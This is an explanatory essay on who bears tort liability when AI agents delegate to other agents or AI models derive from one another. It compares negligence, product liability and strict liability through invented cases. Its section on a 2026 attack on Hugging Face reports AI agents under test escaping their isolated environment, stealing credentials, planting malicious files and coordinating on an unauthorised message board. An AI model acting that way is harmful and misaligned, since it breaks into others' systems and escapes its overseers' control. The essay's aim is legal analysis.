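# Who is liable when AI agents build or direct other AI agents

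## How AI systems come to make other AI systems, and what the law of harm asks

Tort law determines when one person must pay another for an injury. In its classic disputes, few steps separate the careless act from the harm, as when a driver hits a pedestrian or a stove explodes in its buyer's kitchen. AI products often reach people through more steps. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task with little human supervision, may pass part of the work to another company's agent. A hospital's software may run on a small model trained to imitate a modified copy of a model that an AI laboratory released the year before. Ordinary software also increasingly contains code that AI systems wrote. When one of these products hurts someone, the firm that made the first system in the chain may never have heard of the victim or the companies in between.

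### Three kinds of chain

Some chains form during a job, when an orchestrating agent splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called subagents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a plausible layout in which a person or company gives the orchestrating agent a goal, that agent distributes the work among teams of specialised agents, and further agents on the same platform handle security and compliance.

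Coding tools show how one AI agent can start another. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of such tools based on their source code, describes OpenAI's Codex CLI as leaving delegation to the language model. The model has commands for starting a subagent, sending it input, waiting for its result and closing it, and the model's output determines when a subagent starts and what it works on. The software prevents subagents from starting more subagents past a set depth. OpenAI's programmers therefore wrote the commands and the limit, but they did not choose the particular subagents started during a user's job.

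How often agents delegate depends heavily on the product. In a test of questions about large codebases, *SWE Atlas* (2026) recorded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 starting at least one subagent in 96% and 99% of trials, respectively. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 1% and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%, though Google's software also gave them a delegation tool. All four models have since had successors, so the percentages have probably changed. The spread still suggests that the amount of delegation depends on how a developer builds and trains its agent, which might matter to a court. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), which followed 354 runs of each coding agent it tested, found that agents generally start more subagents on harder tasks. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found little benefit from delegation on randomly drawn programming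 tasks. Agents that delegated passed roughly 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than an agent working alone, and their runs cost up to 3.8 times as much.

Those experiments concern coding tools that start their own subagents, but the harder legal problems arise when the agents belong to different firms. Anita Srinivasan notes in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol now provide ways to connect such agents. She does not say how often this happens, and it would be hard to count, because by her account a deployer (the person or firm that puts an AI system to use) may not know which agents further down the chain worked on its behalf.

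Other chains run from model to model. A developer that releases "open weights" publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can build on them. Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Merging combines the weights of several models. Distillation trains a new model, often a smaller one, on an older model's outputs. All three methods produce descendant models, and the firm that trained the first model in the line is the original developer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them.

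The largest model family on Hugging Face is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. Its August count, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Hugging Face's own March total was more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

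Most descendant models matter little, because hardly anyone uses them. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's summer figures, says that 85.6% of all models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. But some descendants are large systems. According to the same report, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released from January to July 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or adapted to particular chips. An American harmed by such a model may find that its original developer is in China.

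Distillation is harder to count than fine-tuning because a distilled model need not contain any of its parent's weights. Unless its maker names the parent, an outsider may see no link between the two. AI agents also publish material that later developers draw on. 凤凰网 reports that software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. Repositories there hold datasets and applications as well as models, so the figure does not measure how many AI systems train other AI systems.

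In the last kind of chain, a coding agent writes software that people or other agents build into something else. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million that month. The share is lower when counted by project. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues, from more than 120,000 repositories, that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found adoption in a sample of newer projects to be more than twice as high as the same researchers had found before.

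The project estimates are probably too low. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) calls many agents "silent" because they change code under the developer's own name and leave no marker. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) adds that human and AI-written lines are often interleaved in the same program, and that people are unlikely to review all of the AI's lines thoroughly at the present volume. These studies measure how much code agents write, but not how much of it ends up inside somebody else's product, which silent authorship makes very hard to measure.

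### Three invented cases

The legal questions are easier to follow with fixed facts.

In Case A, a chain of delegation, a warehouse operator uses an orchestrating agent from firm X. X's agent picks a subagent from firm Y, Y's subagent calls an agent from firm Z, and their combined work ruins $1,000,000 of stock. No human chose Y or Z. The case adapts an example from Srinivasan in which the harm comes from how the agents interact, and no single agent's output explains it. The owner of the stock, either the operator or its customers, would sue. If the customers sue, the operator may be a defendant alongside the three firms.

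In Case B, a lab releases a model with open weights. A software firm fine-tunes it, and a second firm distils the fine-tuned model into a smaller one for a clinic, where a patient receives a harmful dose. The lab is the original developer, the software firm is a modifier (someone who changes a model or system after its release) and the clinic is the deployer. The distilling firm is hard to classify because it trained a new model without changing the old one.

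In Case C, a coding agent writes a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. Another agent copies the library into a pump's control software. Two years later, the pump fails.

The victims differ in how much say they had in the use of AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. The warehouse operator resembles the driver, while the patient in Case B had no say.

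### What a claimant has to show

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that tort law compensates that kind of harm. The last requirement limits the claim in Case C. If the failure damages only the pump, most US courts restrict the buyer to contract law. Tort law applies if the pump injures someone or damages other property.

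What counts as reasonable care? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality, and it remains the standard economic reading of negligence. Skipping a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of that loss which the precaution would remove. Suppose that in Case A firm X could have tested Y's subagent for $2,000, and that the test would have cut the chance of a $1,000,000 loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10,000, so skipping the test was careless. In a real chain P is the difficult term. X would have to estimate the failure rate of an agent that it may never have seen, on a job that nobody has yet described.

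Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the maker's conduct. The claimant must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. Gabison and Xian set out the three kinds of defect that US law recognises. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked part. A design defect affects every copy. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a danger. Manufacturing defects bring strict liability, so the claimant need not prove that the defendant was careless. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is much like a negligence test. Herbosch concedes that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly.

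Product liability appeals to people harmed at the end of a long supply chain because they can bring a claim against anyone in it. But the component-parts doctrine protects many suppliers whose parts were not themselves defective. Product liability also covers only products, and software has features of both a product and a service. Gabison and Xian think that AI agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, and harm from a service is usually dealt with under negligence law. By contrast, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

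A defendant can also owe money for a wrong that someone else committed, which is called vicarious liability. The standard example is an employer who must pay for an employee's carelessness on the job, even if the employer was careful. Vicarious liability does not normally cover wrongs by independent contractors. To tell employees from contractors, courts look at the contract and at how much control the hiring party exercised. In Case A, someone would have to decide whether Z's agent is more like an employee or a contractor, even though the warehouse operator did not know about the agent and gave it no instructions.

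### Two questions about cause

Every one of these routes requires causation, and causation has two parts that everyday speech runs together.

Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In Case C, the pump would have kept running without the faulty library, so writing the library is a factual cause. But if, in Case A, the agents of Y and Z had each sent a command that would have ruined all the stock on its own, Y and Z could each argue that the loss would have happened without its command, and neither command would count as a cause under this test. Courts therefore make an exception for multiple sufficient causes and treat both commands as factual causes.

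Factual causes can be very remote from the harm. Without the lab's open weights in Case B, there would have been no fine-tuned model, distilled model or harmful dose, but the same is true of the company that sold the lab its chips. Scope of liability, which American lawyers also call proximate cause, limits which consequences of wrongful conduct a defendant must pay for. A common way to set this limit is to ask whether the harm is among the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A wrong dose is such a risk if the lab was careless because its model gave dangerous medical advice, but not if its only carelessness was to let the model reproduce copyrighted text, even if the claimant can show an unbroken causal chain from that carelessness to the dose. A later actor's conduct can also put the harm outside the limit, as a superseding cause, and whether it does often depends on what the earlier actor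 could foresee.

### Dividing the bill

When several firms are liable, the law needs a rule for collecting damages from them. Suppose that in Case A the stock belongs to the operator's customers, a court assigns 50% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z, and Z is bankrupt.

Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect the whole $1,000,000 from X. X may then seek contribution from the others. It should recover $300,000 from Y, but it will not recover Z's $200,000. Some states spread a missing share over the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault, so X ends up paying $625,000 and Y $375,000. Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share. The customers receive $500,000 from X and $300,000 from Y, and they bear Z's $200,000. US states disagree about which rule to use, and many mix them, for instance by keeping joint and several liability only for defendants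 above a certain percentage of fault. The choice of rule matters more in long chains, because each added firm may turn out to be insolvent or impossible to find.

The AI system itself pays nothing under either rule. A court can give judgment only against a legal person, such as a human being or a company, and AI systems do not have that status under US, EU, English or Singapore law. An AI system owns no money and cannot buy insurance. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that most law on delegation presumes legally recognised actors on both sides. Vicarious liability also does not fit AI systems well, because an employer normally pays for a wrong that the employee committed, and a system that is not a person cannot, strictly speaking, commit one.

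Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, in an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Herbosch cites a 2021 proposal by Alicia Lai for full personhood. Personhood would do little to compensate the patient in Case B unless somebody also gave the AI system assets to pay with. By contrast, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan observes that the statute does not settle how several such defendants should divide the loss.

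### Five views, and what divides them

There are five main views on which people or companies should pay. Herbosch holds that existing tort law is enough, with what he calls "targeted refinements". Others want the original developer to pay without proof of fault, because they think users are badly placed to find or fix a defect in a model. A third view would shift responsibility from the developer to whoever modifies or deploys the system. A fourth borrows from employment and agency law and makes the person who sets an agent to work liable for its subagents too. Srinivasan and others hold a fifth view, that chains of AI agents need their own rules for allocating liability. Her candidates include joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility.

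Much of the dispute concerns four questions, which the three cases raise to different degrees. The first is whether a later step, such as fine-tuning or distillation, breaks the chain of causation between the lab and the patient in Case B. The second is whether a base model, as in Case B, or a subagent, as in Case A, is a component part. The third is whether anyone can trace harm back through the chain. This is hardest in Case C, where two years have passed and there may be no record of which agent wrote the library. The fourth, which all three cases raise, is who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it, and these may be different parties. Hugging Face reports that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of model downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and that individuals and small collectives do much of the adapting and redistributing. An individual or small collective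 that modifies a model may introduce the fault and be unable to pay for the harm.

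## The view that existing tort law is enough

Tort law applies to a new technology from the start, before any legislature has dealt with it. People who think existing law is enough hold that judges can handle chains of AI agents with ordinary negligence and product liability, adjusting both as cases arrive. Judges in the United States currently have little choice, since few rules govern general-purpose AI models before release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan offers a "qualified defense" of negligence as the main law for these models. The defense is qualified because he thinks that judges must change the law in two places and that lawsuits alone cannot keep the public safe.

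### What negligence can reach

Negligence depends on what a firm did, so it can apply however a model reached the person it harmed. Product liability usually requires a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that this requirement could exclude models used only inside the developer's own firm, stolen models, and many open-weight models. The lab in Case B gave its weights away, so the patient's product liability claim against it might fail however bad the model was. The patient would also have to persuade the court that software is a product, a question no state court had clearly settled, according to Ramakrishnan. In a negligence claim, the patient could skip both arguments and try to prove that a careful lab would have tested the model more or held it back.

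Ramakrishnan also argues on economic grounds that a developer that had to pay for every harm would offer too little. Much of the good that a model does goes to people who never pay its developer, so the developer would bear all the costs of its model while collecting only part of the benefits. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer owes damages whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, its cheapest policy is a model that refuses far too often. Under negligence, it owes damages only if giving the answer was unjustified.

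Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, who both favour strict liability, have replied that governments can subsidise activities that benefit people who don't pay for them. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer could take a general subsidy and still make its model refuse the dosage question, because each answer would still expose it to a claim. He argues that only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and he does not expect one soon. His argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a lab may earn nothing when a clinic uses one. It is weaker for the agents in Case A, because a warehouse operator pays for the automation it benefits from, and the agents' makers can include the cost of accidents in the price.

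### A developer that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives better incentives when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. He imagines a firm with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. Without precautions the chance of disaster is 2%, and the firm can choose among three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Firm's expected loss if always liable |
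|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The figures in the last column are small because the firm can lose only the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, its total expected cost is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so a firm that cares only about money picks the basic programme. If courts instead apply a negligence rule and treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, a firm that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing if disaster strikes. That is less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic programme, so the firm is safer under a negligence rule.

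But the public would do best with the comprehensive programme. If courts require that one, the firm will still keep the basic programme, because its expected cost is $60 million and the comprehensive one costs $200 million. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives firms a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. By his own figures, the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one, unless the firm also fears for its reputation or its managers fear bankruptcy more than these figures reflect.

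### What judges would have to add

Some wrongs would leave the victim with no claim against anyone. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. If a human employee had done it, the customer could sue the employee for fraud, and probably the employer too. But an AI agent cannot commit fraud in law, and negligence law rarely allows claims for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". In Case A the stock is physical property, so the owners have a claim, but they might have had none if the same agents had talked them into ruinous contracts. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it.

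He would also make carelessness easier to prove. When a chatbot urges a child toward suicide, the family can probably find evidence of poor testing, but the search costs money and lowers the settlement they can expect. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", the jury could infer carelessness from the chatbot's behavior alone. Negligence law already allows a similar inference in some accidents, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. A bolder version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

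The inference works best when a single firm is responsible for the behaviour. In Case B the small model plainly malfunctioned, but the jury would still have to decide whether the dose is evidence of carelessness by the firm that distilled the model, the firm that fine-tuned its parent, or the lab. In Case A it may be that no agent malfunctioned, because the loss came from how three agents interacted. Courts have extended the inference to groups before. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it, and the California Supreme Court applied the inference against the doctors and nurses together. But those defendants had all treated the same patient in the same hospital, whereas Y and Z may never have heard of each other.

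If judges in fifty states make such changes separately, the rules may differ from state to state. The American Law Institute is a private body, and judges often follow its summaries of US law. Since 2024 it has been working on principles of civil liability for AI, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University leading the drafting. Courts can use the principles as guidance but will not have to follow them.

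### Whose act is it?

In a chain of agents, each company can also try to blame the machine. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, that the law can already stop this. They separate whether an AI agent is a legal person from to whom its acts should be attributed. A corporation has no mind either, but courts attribute its employees' acts and knowledge to it, and businesses have long made binding contracts through automated systems. In the same way, a court can treat an agent's conduct as that of the people and firms behind it.

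For wrongs that require intent, Gervais and Nay give courts five factors to weigh: how much the agent chose for itself, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted, and how risky the setting was. They tested persistence in fifty trials of repeated failure, and the agents never drifted from their assigned goal. Under the tightest constraints, some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, which nobody had suggested. This is good evidence that an agent's methods can surprise the person who instructed it, but it does not help a court decide which of several firms is liable.

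Gervais and Nay say little about that choice. Developers shape an agent through its training and objectives, deployers decide on safeguards and access, integrators fit the system into other work, and users decide how far to rely on it. From this, a judge in Case A would know to look at all three firms and the operator, but not how to set shares such as 50%, 30% and 20%. Gervais and Nay also concede that fault-based liability "will often be insufficient", because claimants may be unable to prove carelessness when systems are opaque and widely used. On their account, existing law can identify who is responsible, but they suggest compulsory insurance or pooled compensation funds because victims may otherwise go unpaid.

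Their main court example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a claim over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy who had grown attached to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go forward, reasoning about the chatbot's design and its foreseeable effects without asking whether it had a mind. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) recommend the paper's approach to civil litigators as a cleaner way to frame a claim when a defendant points to the system's autonomy, in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*.

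### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has made part of this reasoning law. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from blaming the system's autonomy. In Case A, X cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent chose Y's subagent by itself, and Y, Z and the operator cannot make the equivalent argument. In Case B, the section seems to cover everyone from the lab to the clinic, including the distilling firm, since it developed its own model. It may not cover a website that only stores weights for download.

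The section removes a defence and creates no new claim, so the plaintiff must still prove everything that negligence or product liability requires. Defendants keep their other defences and may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. X could argue that the stock would have spoiled anyway, or that Y should bear most of the loss.

X could also argue that the loss was unforeseeable because no careful firm could have predicted that an agent would do this. The section allows that argument but bars X from saying that its agent did this on its own. The evidence for both could be identical, so judges will have to work out where one ends and the other begins. The section also lets every defendant blame the other defendants, which may be the more useful defence in a long chain.

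### The English statement

In England the same view has semi-official backing. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind judges, but Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

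Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the drafters expect existing contract and tort law to govern most cases and to be flexible enough for the new ones. One of their examples is a hospital trust that uses AI to read scans. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that the firm that built the application may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to spot them and that the errors would cause harm. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* says the trust could not escape liability by blaming the developer, and would have to pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer. If the same rule covered the clinic in Case B, the patient could sue the clinic, which could then seek a contribution from the firms further up the chain.

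When harm has several causes, English courts also sometimes hold a wrongdoer liable for a "material contribution" to it, even though the harm would have happened without that wrongdoer. They have done so mostly in cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence, but Shoosmiths describes the principle as arguably general. In Case A, it could help the owners of the stock if Y and Z had both been careless, but it would not help them prove that either firm had been careless.

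Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the drafters of the English approach think a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. If three firms each build an autonomous agent, that reasoning makes all three more likely to be liable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the drafters also accept that a developer may be liable for creating a "source of danger", but they think that misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation.

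In the Stanford paper, Gervais and Nay want courts to apply vicarious liability to AI agents. The English drafters conclude that nobody is vicariously liable for what an AI does, so an English claimant would need to find a careless human decision in the chain. Both positions are largely predictions about what judges will do. Vos himself says in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* that there are few cases on the subject.

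### Harm that reasonable care would not prevent

Gabriel Weil thinks that negligence fails where advanced AI is most dangerous. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. He argues that some AI behaviour emerges in ways that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so the plaintiff has no precaution to name and the developer escapes liability. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer can always take the precaution of not releasing the model.

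Some earlier cases support Ramakrishnan's view. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a ball hit out of an English cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had defended themselves by calling their models' dangerous behaviour unpredictable and unpreventable, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages. He found none. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

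This answers Weil for models that no careful firm would release, but not for a model whose benefits justify its risks. Suppose a medical model prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes ten that nobody knows how to prevent. Releasing it is reasonable, so the ten families have no claim in negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law may leave some injured people without compensation when paying them would suppress a valuable activity. Supporters of strict liability would make the developer pay the ten families, and changing negligence doctrine will not settle that disagreement.

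His reply also gets weaker further down the chain. The lab in Case B decided to release its model, and a court can judge that decision. The warehouse operator in Case A only hired an agent, perhaps one with a good record, and firm Z only supplied an agent that answered a request. If each decision was reasonable on its own and the loss came from a combination nobody could have foreseen, there may be no careless decision for a court to find.

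Weil adds that causation may be very hard to prove. If a lab skipped a safety test, the claimant must show that the test would have prevented the injury, but nobody can trace a harmful answer through the workings of a large model. Ramakrishnan compares this to cases about missing warnings. Claimants can seldom prove that they would have obeyed a warning that nobody gave, and many courts presume they would have. He expects courts to relax the burden of proof for AI in the same way.

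He defends negligence as a way to decide who pays, but he does not think liability alone can control the risks. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that future claimants could use against it. It may even prefer to publish the weights, because access through its own servers can leave records that tie the model to an attack. He therefore calls for regulation that would let government bodies or independent experts check, before anyone is hurt, whether developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

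### The attack on Hugging Face

Some of these arguments have now reached court because of an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

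Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over a hack of Hugging Face. LASST alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to ABC News' request for comment.

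According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST bases its case on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's data access and fraud statutes. The group alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. It seeks an injunction against unauthorised access to computers and against unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

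California announced its own suit on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state uses the same unfair competition statute and adds public nuisance, a doctrine that lets officials act against conduct that endangers the public. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It seeks civil penalties and court orders to end the danger. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted documents. If true, this is the kind of reluctance to disclose that Ramakrishnan expects from firms facing lawsuits.

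Neither case is an ordinary negligence claim. The plaintiffs are not the company the agents attacked, and they do not seek damages on its behalf. If Hugging Face sued for the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, it might run into the limit on claims for purely financial losses that concerns Ramakrishnan. The duty he proposes would probably help Hugging Face, since breaking into computers is a crime when people do it. It probably could not rely on product liability, because OpenAI was testing experimental models internally and had not sold them.

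Lotz connects LASST's suit with section 1714.46. The section may not apply, because it concerns AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either case. It also does not establish that OpenAI had the knowledge LASST alleges. It is unclear whether a company can "knowingly" enter a computer system through agents if none of its staff knew the agents' plan. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could treat the agents' purposeful conduct as OpenAI's own. LASST's case does not depend entirely on that argument, because LASST also alleges that people at OpenAI knew or chose not to know.

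Neither case requires dividing responsibility. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents, designed the tests and had the job of monitoring them, so everything the hundreds of agents did leads back to one company. Suppose instead that a lab had released the model, a security firm had removed its safeguards, and a contractor had run 700 copies without monitoring them. The lab would have known what the model could do, the security firm would have known that the safeguards were gone, and only the contractor could have seen the attack under way. California's argument that the attack was foreseeable relies on one defendant having all of that information. Section 1714.46 would not prevent three defendants from each arguing that they lacked some of it.

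## The view that the original developer should pay without proof of fault

Under strict liability for the original developer, a lab would have to pay for the harm its model caused even if it had been careful. It could not defend itself by arguing that it knew only part of the danger, and the injured person would not need to find out what anyone at the lab knew.

### The case for charging the lab

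The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" for victims, because a few labs keep their design, training and safety choices to themselves. It also objects to contracts in which developers pass liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), also from the institute, argues that the firms best able to prevent harm currently face the least accountability for it.

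The argument from control works well for a model that a lab runs on its own servers. It works less well in Case B, where the lab designed the original model but never saw the software firm's training data or the small model that the clinic uses. The argument from secrecy covers too many firms, since the patient cannot inspect the internal workings of the lab, the software firm or the distilling firm.

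Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1980 that courts judging negligence consider how carefully a firm acts but not how much it does, so a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, however many there are. Under strict liability, the developer of a medical model would pay even for deaths that nobody knows how to prevent, so it could save money by discovering a precaution that courts don't yet expect.

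### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts have long imposed strict liability for some activities. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the House of Lords made the mill owner pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting, so a demolition crew that takes every precaution must still pay if the blast cracks a neighbour's wall.

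Under the American Law Institute's most recent summary of the doctrine, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. An older version, which many courts still follow, lists six factors, including the activity's value to the community and whether the place is suitable for it.

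Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in a 2024 law review article that courts should put the training and deployment of advanced, unpredictable AI systems in this category. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he calls for legal changes to cover agents' conduct as well as catastrophic risks. He says in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that an agent may do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne advises companies to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents.

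The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that reasonable care is not always enough to prevent harm from AI agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. The evaluator METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. But the attack supports Weil only if OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and California alleges that it had not. If better isolation or monitoring would have stopped the agents, ordinary negligence law is enough for that case.

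The common usage condition may be harder to satisfy. Only a few companies train the largest models, which supports Weil's argument. But the American Law Institute's commentary treats supplying electricity as common usage even where one company does all of it, because nearly everyone is connected to the wires. A judge could easily treat AI the same way.

Chains raise a further problem because courts usually apply the doctrine to whoever carries out the dangerous activity, not to whoever supplied the means. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer, which had also shipped it, strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the doctrine concerns dangerous activities, not dangerous substances, and that careful handling could have prevented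 the leak. Courts have likewise refused to treat the sale of handguns as abnormally dangerous. The lab in Case B would argue that it only supplied a model and that any dangerous activity took place at the clinic.

### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Even under strict liability, a firm would not pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe, because it can never lose more than it owns. Weil calls a risk uninsurable to the extent that the damages would exceed what any firm or insurer could pay. His 2024 article proposes compulsory insurance, and also punitive damages in smaller cases, so that firms pay for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe happens. Punitive damages are added to compensation for the victim's loss, and courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement when a small accident came from the kind of failure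 that could also cause a catastrophe.

In simplified form, the extra award in each smaller case would be

D = p × (L − A) / n

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss, A is the most that the developer and its insurers could pay, and n is the number of smaller cases to expect from the same danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay $100 billion. That leaves $9.9 trillion that nobody could collect, with an expected cost of $990 million. If ten smaller cases are likely, each should carry $99 million in punitive damages.

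A jury would have no reliable way to estimate p. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award could be anywhere from $9.9 million to $990 million. The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court warned that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. Weil's awards would depend on injuries that nobody has suffered yet. A statute that set out the calculation would warn developers, but the ratio of punitive damages to compensation would remain a problem.

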